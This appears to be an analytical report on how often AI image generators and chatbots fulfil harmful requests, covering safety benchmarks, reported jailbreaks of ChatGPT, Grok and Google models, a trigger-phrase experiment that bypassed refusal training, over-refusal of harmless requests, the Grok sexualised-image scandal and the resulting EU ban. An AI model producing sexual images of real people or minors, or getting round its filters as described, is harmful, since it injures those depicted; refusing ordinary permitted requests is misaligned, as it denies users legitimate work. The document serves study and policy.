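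They also had a language model reword the harmless requests. In the sexual category, this cut refusals from 37% to 7% for DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, but only from 68% to 51% for Imagen 3. About a third of the reworded requests no longer meant the same thing. For illegal activities, more than half had changed meaning, so users would often have received a picture of something they hadn't asked for.

It is unclear whether newer models refuse fewer harmless requests. GPT-4o's figures come from OpenAI's own tests and are not comparable with these. OpenAI's documents for Images 2.0 and 2.5 and Google's document for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image give no rate of wrongful refusals. Users still complain, though their complaints can't show how common wrongful refusals are. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum about the image model of that name, a user wrote that the filters blocked whole categories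 of clothing and had made the product useless for professional fashion pictures.

### The BBC investigation of ChatGPT

In 2026 the BBC reported that researchers had induced ChatGPT's image generator to produce images of severe injuries, dead bodies and scenes combining nudity with sexual violence. CybersecAsia, which summarised the investigation, noted that the requests did not explicitly ask for such content. The researchers warned that similar methods could produce sexualised pictures of real people.

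OpenAI replied that it uses several layers of protection and had added safeguards after reviewing the findings. According to people familiar with the tests, small variations on the reported requests still worked afterwards. The new safeguards probably blocked the original requests without fixing the underlying weakness.

A check on the text might miss a request that sounds harmless, but the check on the finished picture should still have caught the result, because a mutilated body looks the same whatever the user typed. Both checks must have failed on the same requests, and shared errors like this make it wrong to multiply their failure rates. One possible cause is that OpenAI trains its safety model to consider the purpose of a request as well as the content of a picture. Wording that makes a request seem innocent could then make the picture seem acceptable too. OpenAI has not published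 an explanation, so this is a guess.

The weakness affected more than one company. In July, researchers at the security firm Mindgard told Axios that a method that had worked on ChatGPT also worked on Grok (*Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026). In October, gen-ai.news reported an attack that got newer image models from OpenAI and Google to produce nude pictures fairly consistently (*OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes*, 2026).

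These findings are consistent with OpenAI's rate of about 1%. OpenAI tested its filters on a fixed list of requests, while an attacker can keep changing a request until it works and then reuse it. The reports concerned nudity and gore, so they do not show whether the additional checks for pictures of minors would also have failed.

### Hosted and downloaded models

Closing accounts is a hosted service's best defense against repeated attempts. OpenAI publishes no separate rate for requests for sexual images of minors, but in the test of Images 2.5, 89.1% of sexual requests were blocked and 0.52% succeeded. If the same rates applied and each attempt were independent, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 41% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9948¹⁰⁰). If the service closed the account at the first block, the chance of succeeding before that would be about 0.6% (0.52 / (0.52 + 89.1)).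 OpenAI acknowledges that some banned users open new accounts, and its investigators look for them.

A provider can also repair a filter after a report like the BBC's and send the hotline evidence about a user who may be abusing a child. Since November 2026, other companies have been able to use OpenAI's tool for detecting abuse images, which the company announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

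None of this applies to a downloaded model, because the checks run on the provider's computers. Cheng and colleagues had to add their own output checker to Stable Diffusion 3.5 to have a filter to measure. There is also no account to close, so someone who wants forbidden pictures can try as often as their computer allows.

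## 2025 to 2026: the same requests in text and in images

In 2026 several research teams tested text and image output side by side. The large companies' systems usually produced harmful pictures more often than harmful text, but the gap varied widely. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave harmful results almost four times as often in pictures as in text, and Google's Gemini 2.5 about one and a half times as often. Some open-weight models gave harmful results more often in text.

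These teams sent only harmful requests, so their results show how often a system fulfils such requests, not how often ordinary requests produce inappropriate content.

### Models that both write and draw

A "unified" model can produce both text and images, which makes it the best subject for comparing the two. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial systems and more than ten open models with 6,802 harmful requests. Four of its tasks had image outputs and three had text outputs.

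An AI model helped write the requests. It took a forbidden element, placed it in an ordinary context, and turned the description into a separate request for each task. The team avoided blunt wording, which simple filters would have caught, and experts removed poor examples. Three AI judges then assessed the results. On a sample, their severity ratings closely matched those of three human raters.

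| Task | Harmful results, GPT-5 | Harmful results, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a picture from a written request | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| Edit a picture | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Combine two pictures | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Edit a picture over several turns | 31.3% | 53.9% |
| Answer a written request in text | 6.2% | 36.4% |
| Answer a picture in text | 5.5% | 26.5% |
| Answer a picture and a question together in text | 12.7% | 36.0% |

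For both systems, even the lowest rate for pictures is higher than the highest rate for text.

However, the picture requests and the text requests were for different things. The team started from 781 descriptions of harmful pictures and 1,226 descriptions of harmful texts. The four picture tasks share one set of targets, the three text tasks share another, and no target appears in both sets. The categories also differ, with seven for pictures and nine for text.

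A different mix of request categories can by itself create a gap between text and picture results. Suppose a system fails on 5% of sexual requests and 45% of violent ones, whether it is writing or drawing. If 80% of the text requests are sexual and 80% of the picture requests are violent, it will fail on 13% of text requests and 37% of picture requests. Lee and colleagues gave each category equal weight, which limits this problem but does not remove it. The Gemini comparison also involves two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro for text and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures.

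The open models showed a similar pattern on the simplest tasks. Of the ten that could produce both images and text from a written request, nine produced harmful images more often than harmful text, mostly by 10 to 17 percentage points.

On harder picture tasks the pattern sometimes reversed, and harmful text was more common than harmful pictures. The model OmniGen2 gave harmful answers to 44% of the written requests for text, but produced harmful pictures in only 17% of the multi-turn edits. Its severity ratings suggest that it drew harmless pictures instead of refusing, probably because it couldn't follow a series of edits.

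*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports less consistent results. Its test set, Uni-SafeBench, has 2,939 harmful requests, including 630 for text and 390 for new pictures. An AI judge assessed each result twice, once with a summary of what the user wanted and once without. A result counted as safe only if it passed both times.

Both teams tested the three open models in this table.

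| Model | UniSAFE: harmful pictures | UniSAFE: harmful text | Uni-SafeBench: unsafe pictures | Uni-SafeBench: unsafe text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o2 | 65.8% | 54.1% | 34.1% | 10.6% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 50.3% | 33.8% | 36.5% |
| Bagel | 66.8% | 54.5% | 36.4% | 48.6% |

In UniSAFE, all three models did worse in images than in text. In Uni-SafeBench, Janus-Pro did slightly worse in text and Bagel clearly worse. The gap was much larger for Emu3 and JanusFlow. More than 80% of their text was unsafe, compared with 29% and 24% of their images, respectively.

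In the tests by Peng and colleagues, the open unified models refused none of the harmful requests for new pictures, although Show-o2 refused 52% of the harmful requests for text and Janus-Pro refused 40%. The safe pictures must therefore have been mild interpretations or failed attempts, like the unconvincing pictures that made some Stable Diffusion models look safe in 2024. The open models were less safe in pictures than in text when measured by refusals, although several were safer when measured by what they produced.

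### Chatbots and image generators from the same companies

Most people use chatbots and image generators that companies trained separately, even if both appear in one product. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five chatbots and two image generators. Google and ByteDance each made one of the chatbots and one of the image generators.

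On standard tests, the five chatbots gave safe answers to between 67% and 92% of text requests. The range was almost the same, 68% to 92%, when the requests included pictures, so reading pictures did not seem to make the chatbots much less safe. On 315 openly harmful requests, Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, scored 60%, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 scored 48%. The report's detailed results give lower figures for the same test, 52% and 40%. On either set of figures, both image generators scored below the weakest chatbot.

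The tests differed in other ways. One of the five text tests used multiple-choice questions to measure social bias, which has little to do with refusing harmful requests. Without it, the two companies' chatbots would each average about 85%, still at least 25 percentage points above the same company's image generator. The team had also removed easy questions from three of the text tests, which probably lowered the chatbots' scores.

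The results changed when Ma and colleagues used methods designed to get past the safeguards. The table gives the published scores, and its last row gives a recalculation.

| Share of results that were safe | Google chatbot | Google image generator | ByteDance chatbot | ByteDance image generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tests | 88% | 60% | 82% | 48% |
| Under attack, as published | 41% | 54% | 31% | 20% |
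| Under attack, counting blocked image requests as safe | 41% | 72% | 31% | 62% |

The published image scores under attack need recalculating because they count only harmless pictures and leave out blocked requests, although a block also prevents a harmful picture. With blocked requests included, both image generators did better than the same company's chatbot.

This doesn't show that image generators resist attacks better, because the team tried 30 methods on the chatbots, some involving long conversations, and only two on the image generators. The automatic judge was also strict with text. It labelled 60% of the answers from Google's chatbot as refusals but only 41% as safe, so it must have rated many refusals as unsafe. Some refusals go on to give harmful information, but if every refusal counted as safe, the chatbot would score at least 60%, which would remove much of its apparent disadvantage.

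### Fake evidence for false claims

Elections are a practical example of the gap. In August 2026 the Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, published the study "Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?" Hendrix (2026) discussed it with one of the researchers in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The team asked popular chatbots about common falsehoods, such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. Ahmed (2026), another member of the team, wrote in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently pushed back.

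According to AInauten's summary of the study, *Chatbots argue against election conspiracy theories, then willingly illustrate them*, the same companies' image generators produced fake evidence for such claims on request. Most of the chatbots also failed to recognise AI-generated pictures, audio or video, even if they had made it themselves. A voter who asked a chatbot whether such a picture was real might therefore get no useful warning.

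In October, Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, repeated the picture tests on six image generators. Only one company had made real safety improvements since the spring. The problem was not new, since CCDH's *Fake Image Factories* had reported in 2024 that leading image generators produced election disinformation in 41% of tests. (CCDH is the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.)

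The results differ sharply, but the chatbots were asked whether a claim was true, while the image generators were asked to carry out an instruction. A closer comparison would be to ask a chatbot to write a false news story about the same claim. Chatbots sometimes write such stories. Ahmed describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to write almost 100 fabricated stories under the names of seven invented reporters. Legitimate outlets published some of the stories.

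*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies pictures like these more broadly. It uses "functional visual harm" to mean the danger in what a picture helps someone do, rather than in what it shows. One example is a cheerful cartoon poster that gives unsafe advice about medicines. A filter for violent or sexual content would not detect it because it contains neither.

The team wrote 669 requests for pictures that would serve a harmful purpose, such as false records, imitation websites and instructions for dangerous acts, and sent them to 11 image generators from five companies. The generators refused 2.45% of the requests on average, or about 16 each, with rates ranging from 0.45% to 5.38%. AI judges rated how fully each picture achieved the harmful aim on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.46.

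These refusal rates are much lower than those for sexual content. In OpenAI's own test of ChatGPT Images 2.5, for instance, the safeguards blocked 89% of forbidden sexual requests. Companies seem to have focused on blocking pictures that are offensive to look at. Zhu and colleagues' figures therefore don't show how often models refuse harmful requests in general, let alone sexual ones.

They also don't show that chatbots would have done better, because the team did not send the requests to chatbots. Five raters did compare 100 generated pictures with text versions of the same content, and on average they rated the pictures as more useful for all five kinds of harmful purpose. The difference was largest for fabricated evidence and simulated screens. For example, a picture of a receipt may convince someone who would not believe a written description of one. An image generator can therefore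 do more damage than a chatbot even if both fulfil the same share of harmful requests.

### Refusal training that mostly covers text

Many image generators have had no refusal training, and diffusion models can't write a refusal. The tests suggest that unified models often don't write one when the user asks for a picture, although they could.

Lee and colleagues distinguished between refusals written by the model and requests blocked by the surrounding system. When GPT-5 declined a text request, it usually wrote a refusal. For picture requests, the team saw only system blocks with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and no refusals written by the models. The commercial systems thus appear to have one fewer layer of protection for pictures than for text. This may not be true of every product, since OpenAI's earlier tests of GPT-4o found that the chat model refused some picture requests.

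For open models, part of the explanation is the program that runs them. In its standard image mode, Janus-Pro must start its answer with a marker that opens a picture, so it cannot write a refusal first. Peng and colleagues also blame the separate route that many open models use for making pictures, which leaves no natural place for a refusal.

Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) looked for a deeper cause in *Modal Aphasia*. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5, to draw nine well-known film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them in words. The pictures failed about 6% of the requirements on the team's checklists, and the descriptions failed about 45%. The model could draw details that it couldn't correctly put into words. The team named this "modal aphasia", after aphasia, the medical term for losing the ability to use language.

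They then reproduced the effect under controlled conditions by training two small unified models to draw 600 invented people from their names. The models drew the right hair, eyes and accessories most of the time, but did little better than chance when asked about the same features in text. Evidently, they could not use what they had learned about drawing these people to describe them in writing.

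This could weaken a safeguard that relies on words. To test the idea safely, Aerni and colleagues used pictures of feet as their proxy concept:

1. They trained Janus-Pro to draw feet in response to a very rare expression.
2. They trained it to refuse requests that mentioned feet by their ordinary name or in deliberately altered spellings, and to accept harmless requests.
3. They tested it with the ordinary word and with the rare expression.

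The model refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word but only 24% of those that used the rare expression. It accepted all the harmless requests. In the standard image mode, where it could not refuse, it still drew recognisable feet. Refusal training had taught the model to react to certain words but had not removed its ability to make the picture.

The experiment shows that this weakness can occur, but not how common it is. The researchers deliberately created the link between the rare expression and the picture, they used one small model, and refusal rates varied considerably between three training runs. They also didn't run a text-only version of the test. Chatbots can also fail on unusual wording, so it isn't clear how much of the drop from 89% to 24% is specific to pictures.

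Training a language model to generate images can also weaken its refusals in text. The unified models Show-o2, Tar-7B and Bagel all build on the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Peng and colleagues found that the original model gave safe results for 98% of the harmful text requests, compared with 89% for Show-o2, 66% for Tar-7B and 51% for Bagel.

Peng and colleagues examined how each model started its answers to the 630 harmful text requests. The combined probability that the first word would be one typical of a refusal was about 94% in the original model, 17% in Tar-7B and almost zero in Bagel. Further training often weakens refusals in language models, so learning to generate images may not be the specific cause. But losing much of the protection that made text safer helps to explain why some open models are no safer with text than with images.

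### Details that the request leaves open

An image generator has to show a person with a face, a clothed or naked body, and an apparent age, all of which a text can leave out.

Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, found that image generators also fill in gender when a request leaves it out. They gave several generators the same ten requests for explicit pictures, which used only neutral words such as "a person". One model drew women 80% of the time, and another drew men 82% of the time. The wording was the same, so the difference came from the models. In the earlier test with 50 countries, Stable Diffusion likewise added nudity that the prompts hadn't mentioned.

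The same is true of age, with much more serious consequences. A request for a sexual picture of an adult, or one that gives no age, could produce a picture of someone who looks under 18. This problem doesn't arise when a chatbot writes about "a woman", because the reader can't see how old she looks. Developers therefore have reason to check the apparent age of everyone in a sexual or revealing picture, even if the request didn't mention a child.

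This difference is a good reason to expect more accidents from image generators than from chatbots. It does less to explain the gaps that Lee, Ma and their colleagues measured, because filling in missing details mainly affects innocent or ambiguous requests, and their tests used only harmful ones.

### Harm that is hard to judge before the picture exists

A request for a picture is usually much shorter than a full description of the result. The safety of an edit also depends on the uploaded photograph, and a model can combine two harmless pictures into a harmful one. Lee and colleagues wrote many of their requests to test this. GPT-5 failed more often when it combined two pictures (35%) than when it drew from text alone (26%). Gemini 2.5 failed equally often on both tasks, but more often on edits.

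Text can hide harm in the same way. When GPT-5 answered a question and a picture together, it failed twice as often as it did on written requests. But a provider can check a text answer as the chatbot writes it and stop it partway through. A diffusion model's early stages are mostly noise, so a filter may have little to judge until the picture is nearly finished.

Even a finished picture can be hard to assess without knowing what the user asked for, because a small change to a photograph may look innocent on its own. Peng and colleagues compared their automatic judge with human experts. For edited pictures, the judge and the experts agreed 93% of the time when they had the user's intention, but only 80% when they had the picture alone. For text, they agreed 98% of the time with the intention and 96% without it.

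Zhu and colleagues found the same problem when they tested existing safety filters on 500 pictures that people had confirmed as harmful. The filters that checked only the picture caught between 2% and 44% of them. One of these, Llama Guard 4, caught 15% from the picture alone and 43% when it also checked the request.

Better instructions helped more. The team told an AI model to check separately whether a picture contained relevant content, whether that content was harmful, and whether the picture's design supported the harm. This raised the same model's detection rate from 63% to 91%, with no false alarms on 200 harmless pictures. The team had designed the checks for the kinds of harm in the test pictures, so the checks might work less well on other kinds. Still, the result suggests that low detection rates for pictures are avoidable, and that they occur partly because developers built their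 filters to look for something else.

Models are also poor at judging whether their own output is unsafe. When Lee and colleagues asked each model about its own output, the answers from most of the leading models matched the outside judges' verdicts only about 60% of the time. A provider that relied on a model to check its own pictures would miss many harmful ones.

### Newer models that understand more

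The newest image generators can follow instructions that older ones misunderstood. Leng and colleagues tested whether this makes them less safe by comparing two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five newer models that combine language and image generation. They used 1,184 requests, many from the collections that Qu's and Schramowski's teams had assembled for the first public generators, and made ten pictures per request. They switched off all external filters, so the results apply to the models, not to finished products.

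The newer models produced more unsafe pictures overall. On a set of long, detailed requests, the two versions of Stable Diffusion produced unsafe pictures 28% and 20% of the time, while the newer models did so 30% to 61% of the time. When the researchers translated these requests into Chinese, Stable Diffusion produced no unsafe pictures because it could not interpret them. Two of the newer models still produced unsafe pictures 18% and 24% of the time.

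Leng and colleagues attribute much of the difference to comprehension. They took 50 complicated requests from a message board and counted the damaged pictures, such as meaningless patterns or images of garbled text. One version of Stable Diffusion produced 80% damaged pictures and the other 66%, while none of the newer models produced more than 5%. The classifier rated almost all of the damaged pictures as safe, so a model with 80% damaged pictures can't have an unsafe rate much above 20%, even if every intact picture is unsafe.

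The researchers also replaced the offensive words with harmless ones. Stable Diffusion damaged about as many pictures as before, so the failures came from difficulty with complicated language rather than a hidden safeguard against offensive words.

Zhu and colleagues similarly found that, among the 11 generators they tested, those that followed the requests more accurately also made more harmful pictures. This is partly true by definition, because every request was for harmful content. But it also confirms that developers had not added enough safeguards to offset their models' growing skill.

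The same thing can happen in text. Lee and colleagues found that a unified model called Show-o gave harmful answers to 16% of written requests, while its more capable successor, Show-o2, did so for 54%. When the request was a picture, Show-o gave no harmful answers, but its ratings show that it did not refuse either. It seems to have been too weak to produce a harmful answer. Better understanding can therefore make new models riskier than old ones, but it doesn't by itself explain why pictures are riskier than text.

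Better comprehension can also help a safeguard. A model that recognises a veiled request can refuse or change it, as OpenAI's "thinking mode" does, if its developers have trained it to. The risk comes from improving a model's comprehension without training it how to respond to requests it recognises as harmful.

### Where the gap narrows or reverses

The provider can matter as much as the kind of output. In the UniSAFE test, Gemini 2.5 gave harmful text answers to between 27% and 36% of requests. GPT-5 gave harmful results for a similar share of image requests, between 26% and 35%.

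Safeguards also vary by type of content. Lee and colleagues found that the models they examined most closely were relatively good at avoiding sexual content but worse at avoiding violent pictures. The models were also weak against requests about illegal and dangerous activities, in both text and pictures. Ma and colleagues found that the image generators refused sexual requests more often than most other types of request. Commercial image services have strict filters for nudity, so a general gap between text and pictures is weak evidence of how they handle sexual requests.

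Results differ even between categories with similar names. Lee and colleagues list disturbing content among the areas where models did relatively well. Ma and colleagues found it was the worst category for image generators, with at least one of the two generators giving unsafe results more than 76% of the time. The teams collected their examples differently, and "disturbing" is a matter of judgement.

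The choice of judge also affects the results, more for some tasks than for others. Peng and colleagues repeated part of their assessment with a much larger AI model as the judge. The share of results rated unsafe in context rose only from 21.7% to 22.2% when the task was to write harmful text, but it rose from 36.0% to 42.3% for edited pictures and from 31.4% to 42.0% for text answers to a harmful question about a harmful picture. A team could therefore widen or narrow the measured gap by changing only the judge.

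These results support the claim that the major commercial systems have been more likely to fulfil harmful requests for pictures than for text, at least when nobody is using specialised methods to defeat their safeguards. The evidence is strongest for violence. For fake documents it is only suggestive, because image generators refuse few requests but there are no matching tests of chatbots. The claim does not hold for every open model, and it is uncertain for systems under attack. The pattern probably reflects where companies have focused their safety work more than anything inherent to pictures, since the systems with the safest text are those whose developers trained them most carefully to refuse.

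### Chatbots' own failures involving minors

In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document on what the company's chatbots could say allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages allowing this after Reuters asked about them.

This was primarily a failure of policy. Refusal training teaches a model to follow its developer's rules, so even perfect training would not have prevented conversations that the rules permitted. The danger also differed from the one that image filters address, because the child was the user and the conversation itself was harmful.

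A company's models can also write sexual material about children for adult users. In May 2025 the security firm Enkrypt AI reported that two models from one developer were about 60 times as likely to produce text related to child sexual exploitation as two leading competitors' models. Enkrypt sells safety testing, so it has a commercial interest in finding problems. The ratio is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates. A model 60 times as likely to fail would do so on 0.6% of requests if the competitors failed on one in 10,000, but on 60% if they failed on one in 100.

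Counts of AI-generated CSAM cover only images and video, so image generators would account for all the material in those counts even if chatbots wrote abusive text every day. A fair comparison would require making the same requests involving minors for both text and images, but outside researchers can't legally test the image requests. Developers therefore can't use the gaps measured with violence, adult nudity or false documents to determine which of their products is more likely to produce sexual content involving minors, and both need their own safeguards.

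## January 2026: Grok's sexualised images and the laws that followed

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began using its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children, and Grok posted the results publicly. CCDH estimated that it produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show minors. Grok is a hosted model, so its maker, Elon Musk's xAI, could have checked every request, photograph and result. Investigations and lawsuits followed in several countries. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce child abuse images and lack adequate safeguards.

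### What Grok's safeguards missed

Reports that users were having Grok change women's clothes into bikinis or underwear first appeared in May 2025. Such requests multiplied after X added an image-editing feature in late December. Over ten minutes on 2 January, Reuters counted 102 attempts to put women in bikinis. The researcher Genevieve Oh monitored Grok's posts for 24 hours and found roughly 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" pictures an hour, according to Fortune (2026). Unlike other image generators, Grok could immediately distribute its pictures to an audience on X. Many victims said X never answered their reports.

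xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. Grok's refusals covered only part of this. It typically declined to produce nudity but accepted requests to show people in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI.

A ban on editing photorealistic pictures of children, like OpenAI's in 2025, would have protected children on X better than a rule about nudity. It would have stopped most edits of children's photographs, even if the classifier missed a few.

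xAI also had few people working on safety. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. Vergnolle, who has studied X's legal duties, concludes that xAI removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Several lawsuits make the same accusation. The courts have yet to decide whether xAI acted deliberately, but the pictures themselves show that the safeguards were inadequate.

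### The restrictions and how well they worked

X and xAI tightened the rules in stages:

- **9 January.** X stopped Grok's public account from making pictures for users who did not pay. Everyone could still use X's separate editing button and Grok's own app and website.
- **14 January.** X blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing, worldwide and for all users. It blocked newly generated pictures of this kind only in places where they are illegal.
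- **March.** xAI limited image generation in Grok's app and on its website to paying subscribers.

Restricting a tool to subscribers makes users easier to identify but does not stop them producing abusive pictures. The 14 January block addressed that problem but was incomplete. On 26 January, CBS News reported that verified X users and people using the separate app or website could still use Grok to undress people in photographs.

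X was also slow to remove existing pictures. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still online, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US politician on Grok's website, as Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported. People could have made these before the restrictions, so they are clearer evidence of poor removal than of failing filters. But Mindgard's researchers got past the filters in July, so the filters were still unreliable. These findings don't show how well Grok's protections for minors worked, because journalists and researchers could not lawfully test them.

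### The estimate of 3 million images

CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 pictures from the 4.6 million that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 9 January. It used AI to help classify them and multiplied the shares it found by the total. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts. The last column below is calculated from those counts.

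| | Pictures in the sample | Share of the sample | Estimated total | 95% range from sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised pictures of adults or children | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Sexualised pictures of likely children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 | about 19,000 to 28,000 |

If *p* is the share in the sample and *n* is the sample size, the range is approximately:

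*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For the pictures of children, *p* is 0.00505 and *n* is 20,000, so the margin is 0.00098. Multiplying this by 4.6 million gives a margin of about 4,500 pictures either way. The estimate for children is much less precise in relative terms because it is based on only 101 pictures.

The formula accounts only for random sampling error. Even a small rate of classification errors could change the figure for children considerably. If the analysis wrongly labelled one in 500 of the sexualised adults as a child, those mistakes would account for about 26 of the 101 pictures. The analysis could also have missed teenagers who look like adults. An error in the total of 4.6 million would change both estimates in proportion.

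CCDH defined "sexualised" broadly, including pictures of people in sexual poses or situations and photorealistic pictures of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. An AFP report on SpaceDaily said that CCDH did not specify how many pictures users made without the consent of the person shown. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves or generated people who do not exist.

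The 23,000 pictures are therefore not confirmed CSAM, and Vergnolle is wrong to write that Grok produced "at least" that many CSAM images. A picture of a child in swimwear can be degrading and harmful without showing sexually explicit conduct. The figure is also a central estimate, not a minimum. However, it covers only what Grok posted on X, not its app or website, where Wired found much more explicit material.

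Other counts support the overall scale. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised pictures of women. Its analysis covered nine days and left out men and children, which explains some of the difference from CCDH's figure. At Oh's hourly rate, Grok would also have produced about 1.8 million pictures in 11 days.

AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 pictures from an overlapping period, starting on 25 December. People wore minimal clothing in 53% of them, and 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. The 2% includes innocent pictures and some 18-year-olds, who are adults. About 30 pictures, or roughly 0.15% of the sample, showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. CCDH's share was three times as high, but it used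 a broader definition and mostly later pictures.

All these figures measure volume rather than how often Grok fulfilled harmful requests, so they can't be compared with the failure rates from tests of other image generators. They do show how much damage a hosted service with weak safeguards and a large audience can do.

### xAI's position

xAI at first answered journalists with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies". On 14 January, Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had generated, "literally zero". This does not contradict CCDH's estimate, which includes children in swimwear. It is harder to reconcile with another analysis by AI Forensics, of 800 items from Grok's app and website. Almost 10% appeared to show very young, photorealistic people in sexual activity, though apparent age is not proof that the people were meant to be minors.

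By November the tone had changed, and X called the protection of children "non-negotiable" in a statement described in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026). X blamed users who had deliberately broken the terms of service and worked hard to get around the safeguards. It also said that it had acted promptly and that Grok's protections were designed to refuse any request for explicit images of minors or real people.

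Short, plain requests were enough in January, so the claim that users had to work hard does not fit that month, though it may be truer of later cases. xAI has also tried to make users bear the legal consequences. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of making CSAM with Grok, in its first case of this kind, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Users who make such material are responsible for it, but that does not settle whether xAI should have prevented them from making it.

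xAI reports suspected abuse to NCMEC, the US hotline. NCMEC has complained that the reports almost always lack key information, which makes more than 90% of them useless, according to Dupré.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted fastest, blocking Grok between 10 and 16 January and restoring access by 1 February. Malaysia restored access after X added safeguards, and the Philippines after xAI promised to remove certain tools. Formal investigations and lawsuits have taken much longer.

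| Place | Main steps in 2026 |
|---|---|
| European Union | The European Commission announced an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. It was still open on 3 December. |
| Ireland | The data protection authority opened an investigation in February. By March, police had 244 investigations, about half of them concerning CSAM. |
| United Kingdom | The media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation in January, and the data protection authority opened others into X and xAI in February. The MP Jess Asato sued in June over sexualised images of her. |
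| France | Police searched X's Paris offices in February. Musk did not attend a hearing in April, and prosecutors said they would continue without him. |
| Canada | The Privacy Commissioner found in June that Grok had violated privacy law. |
| California | The attorney general opened an investigation in January. In March, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI there over abuse images made from their photographs. |
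| Other US states and cities | Baltimore sued xAI in March under consumer-protection law. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November. |

Oregon and Virginia allege that the companies misled consumers about safety and deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. Consumer law lets the states challenge how the companies designed and advertised Grok without having to show that the companies made each image. According to Clubic, SpaceX estimated its Grok-related legal risks at more than €460 million in a filing before its stock-market listing.

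The main issue in the EU case is risk assessment. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks that their services create. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports. In one, X called the spread of CSAM on the platform a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or closely related to it.

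She doubts that Europe needs new laws when it has not fully enforced the existing ones. The Grok case supports her view, since the Commission had reached no decision more than ten months after the case began. But the duty to assess risks applies only to very large platforms, while a ban on the AI system itself also covers small websites that offer only nudification.

### The EU prohibition

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds the new ban to the AI Act. Article 5(1)(ba) covers intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented, and Article 5(1)(bb) covers CSAM. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms.

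A general ability to make pictures is not enough to break the law. A provider may not put an AI system that generates CSAM on the market or into service if either of these conditions holds:

- Producing such material is the system's intended purpose.
- Producing it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that requires no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and correct any misuse that people observe or report.

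The second condition matters most for general-purpose products like Grok, because without it a company could escape the ban by showing that it had built its system for something else.

The rule for deployers (organisations and professionals who use an AI system) is narrower. They break it only if they use a system for the purpose of producing the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for private purposes, but they remain subject to criminal law.

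The regulation uses the definition of CSAM in a 2011 EU directive. Broadly, this covers depictions of children, or people who appear to be children, in real or simulated sexually explicit conduct, and depictions of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. Unlike the rule on intimate images, the definition does not require an identifiable victim, and consent is irrelevant.

The rule on intimate images excludes pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. Many of Grok's pictures showed people in bikinis. Those of adults would fall outside the ban, and pictures of children in swimwear probably would too unless they met the directive's definition of CSAM. The ban therefore leaves out much of what made Grok notorious in January, although data protection, privacy and platform law may still apply.

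A company that breaks the ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Tech Policy Press. The Commission can enforce the rules for AI built into a very large platform, and it starts with the platform's own risk assessments. If a platform leaves its chatbot out of those assessments, the Commission lacks that starting point but can still investigate.

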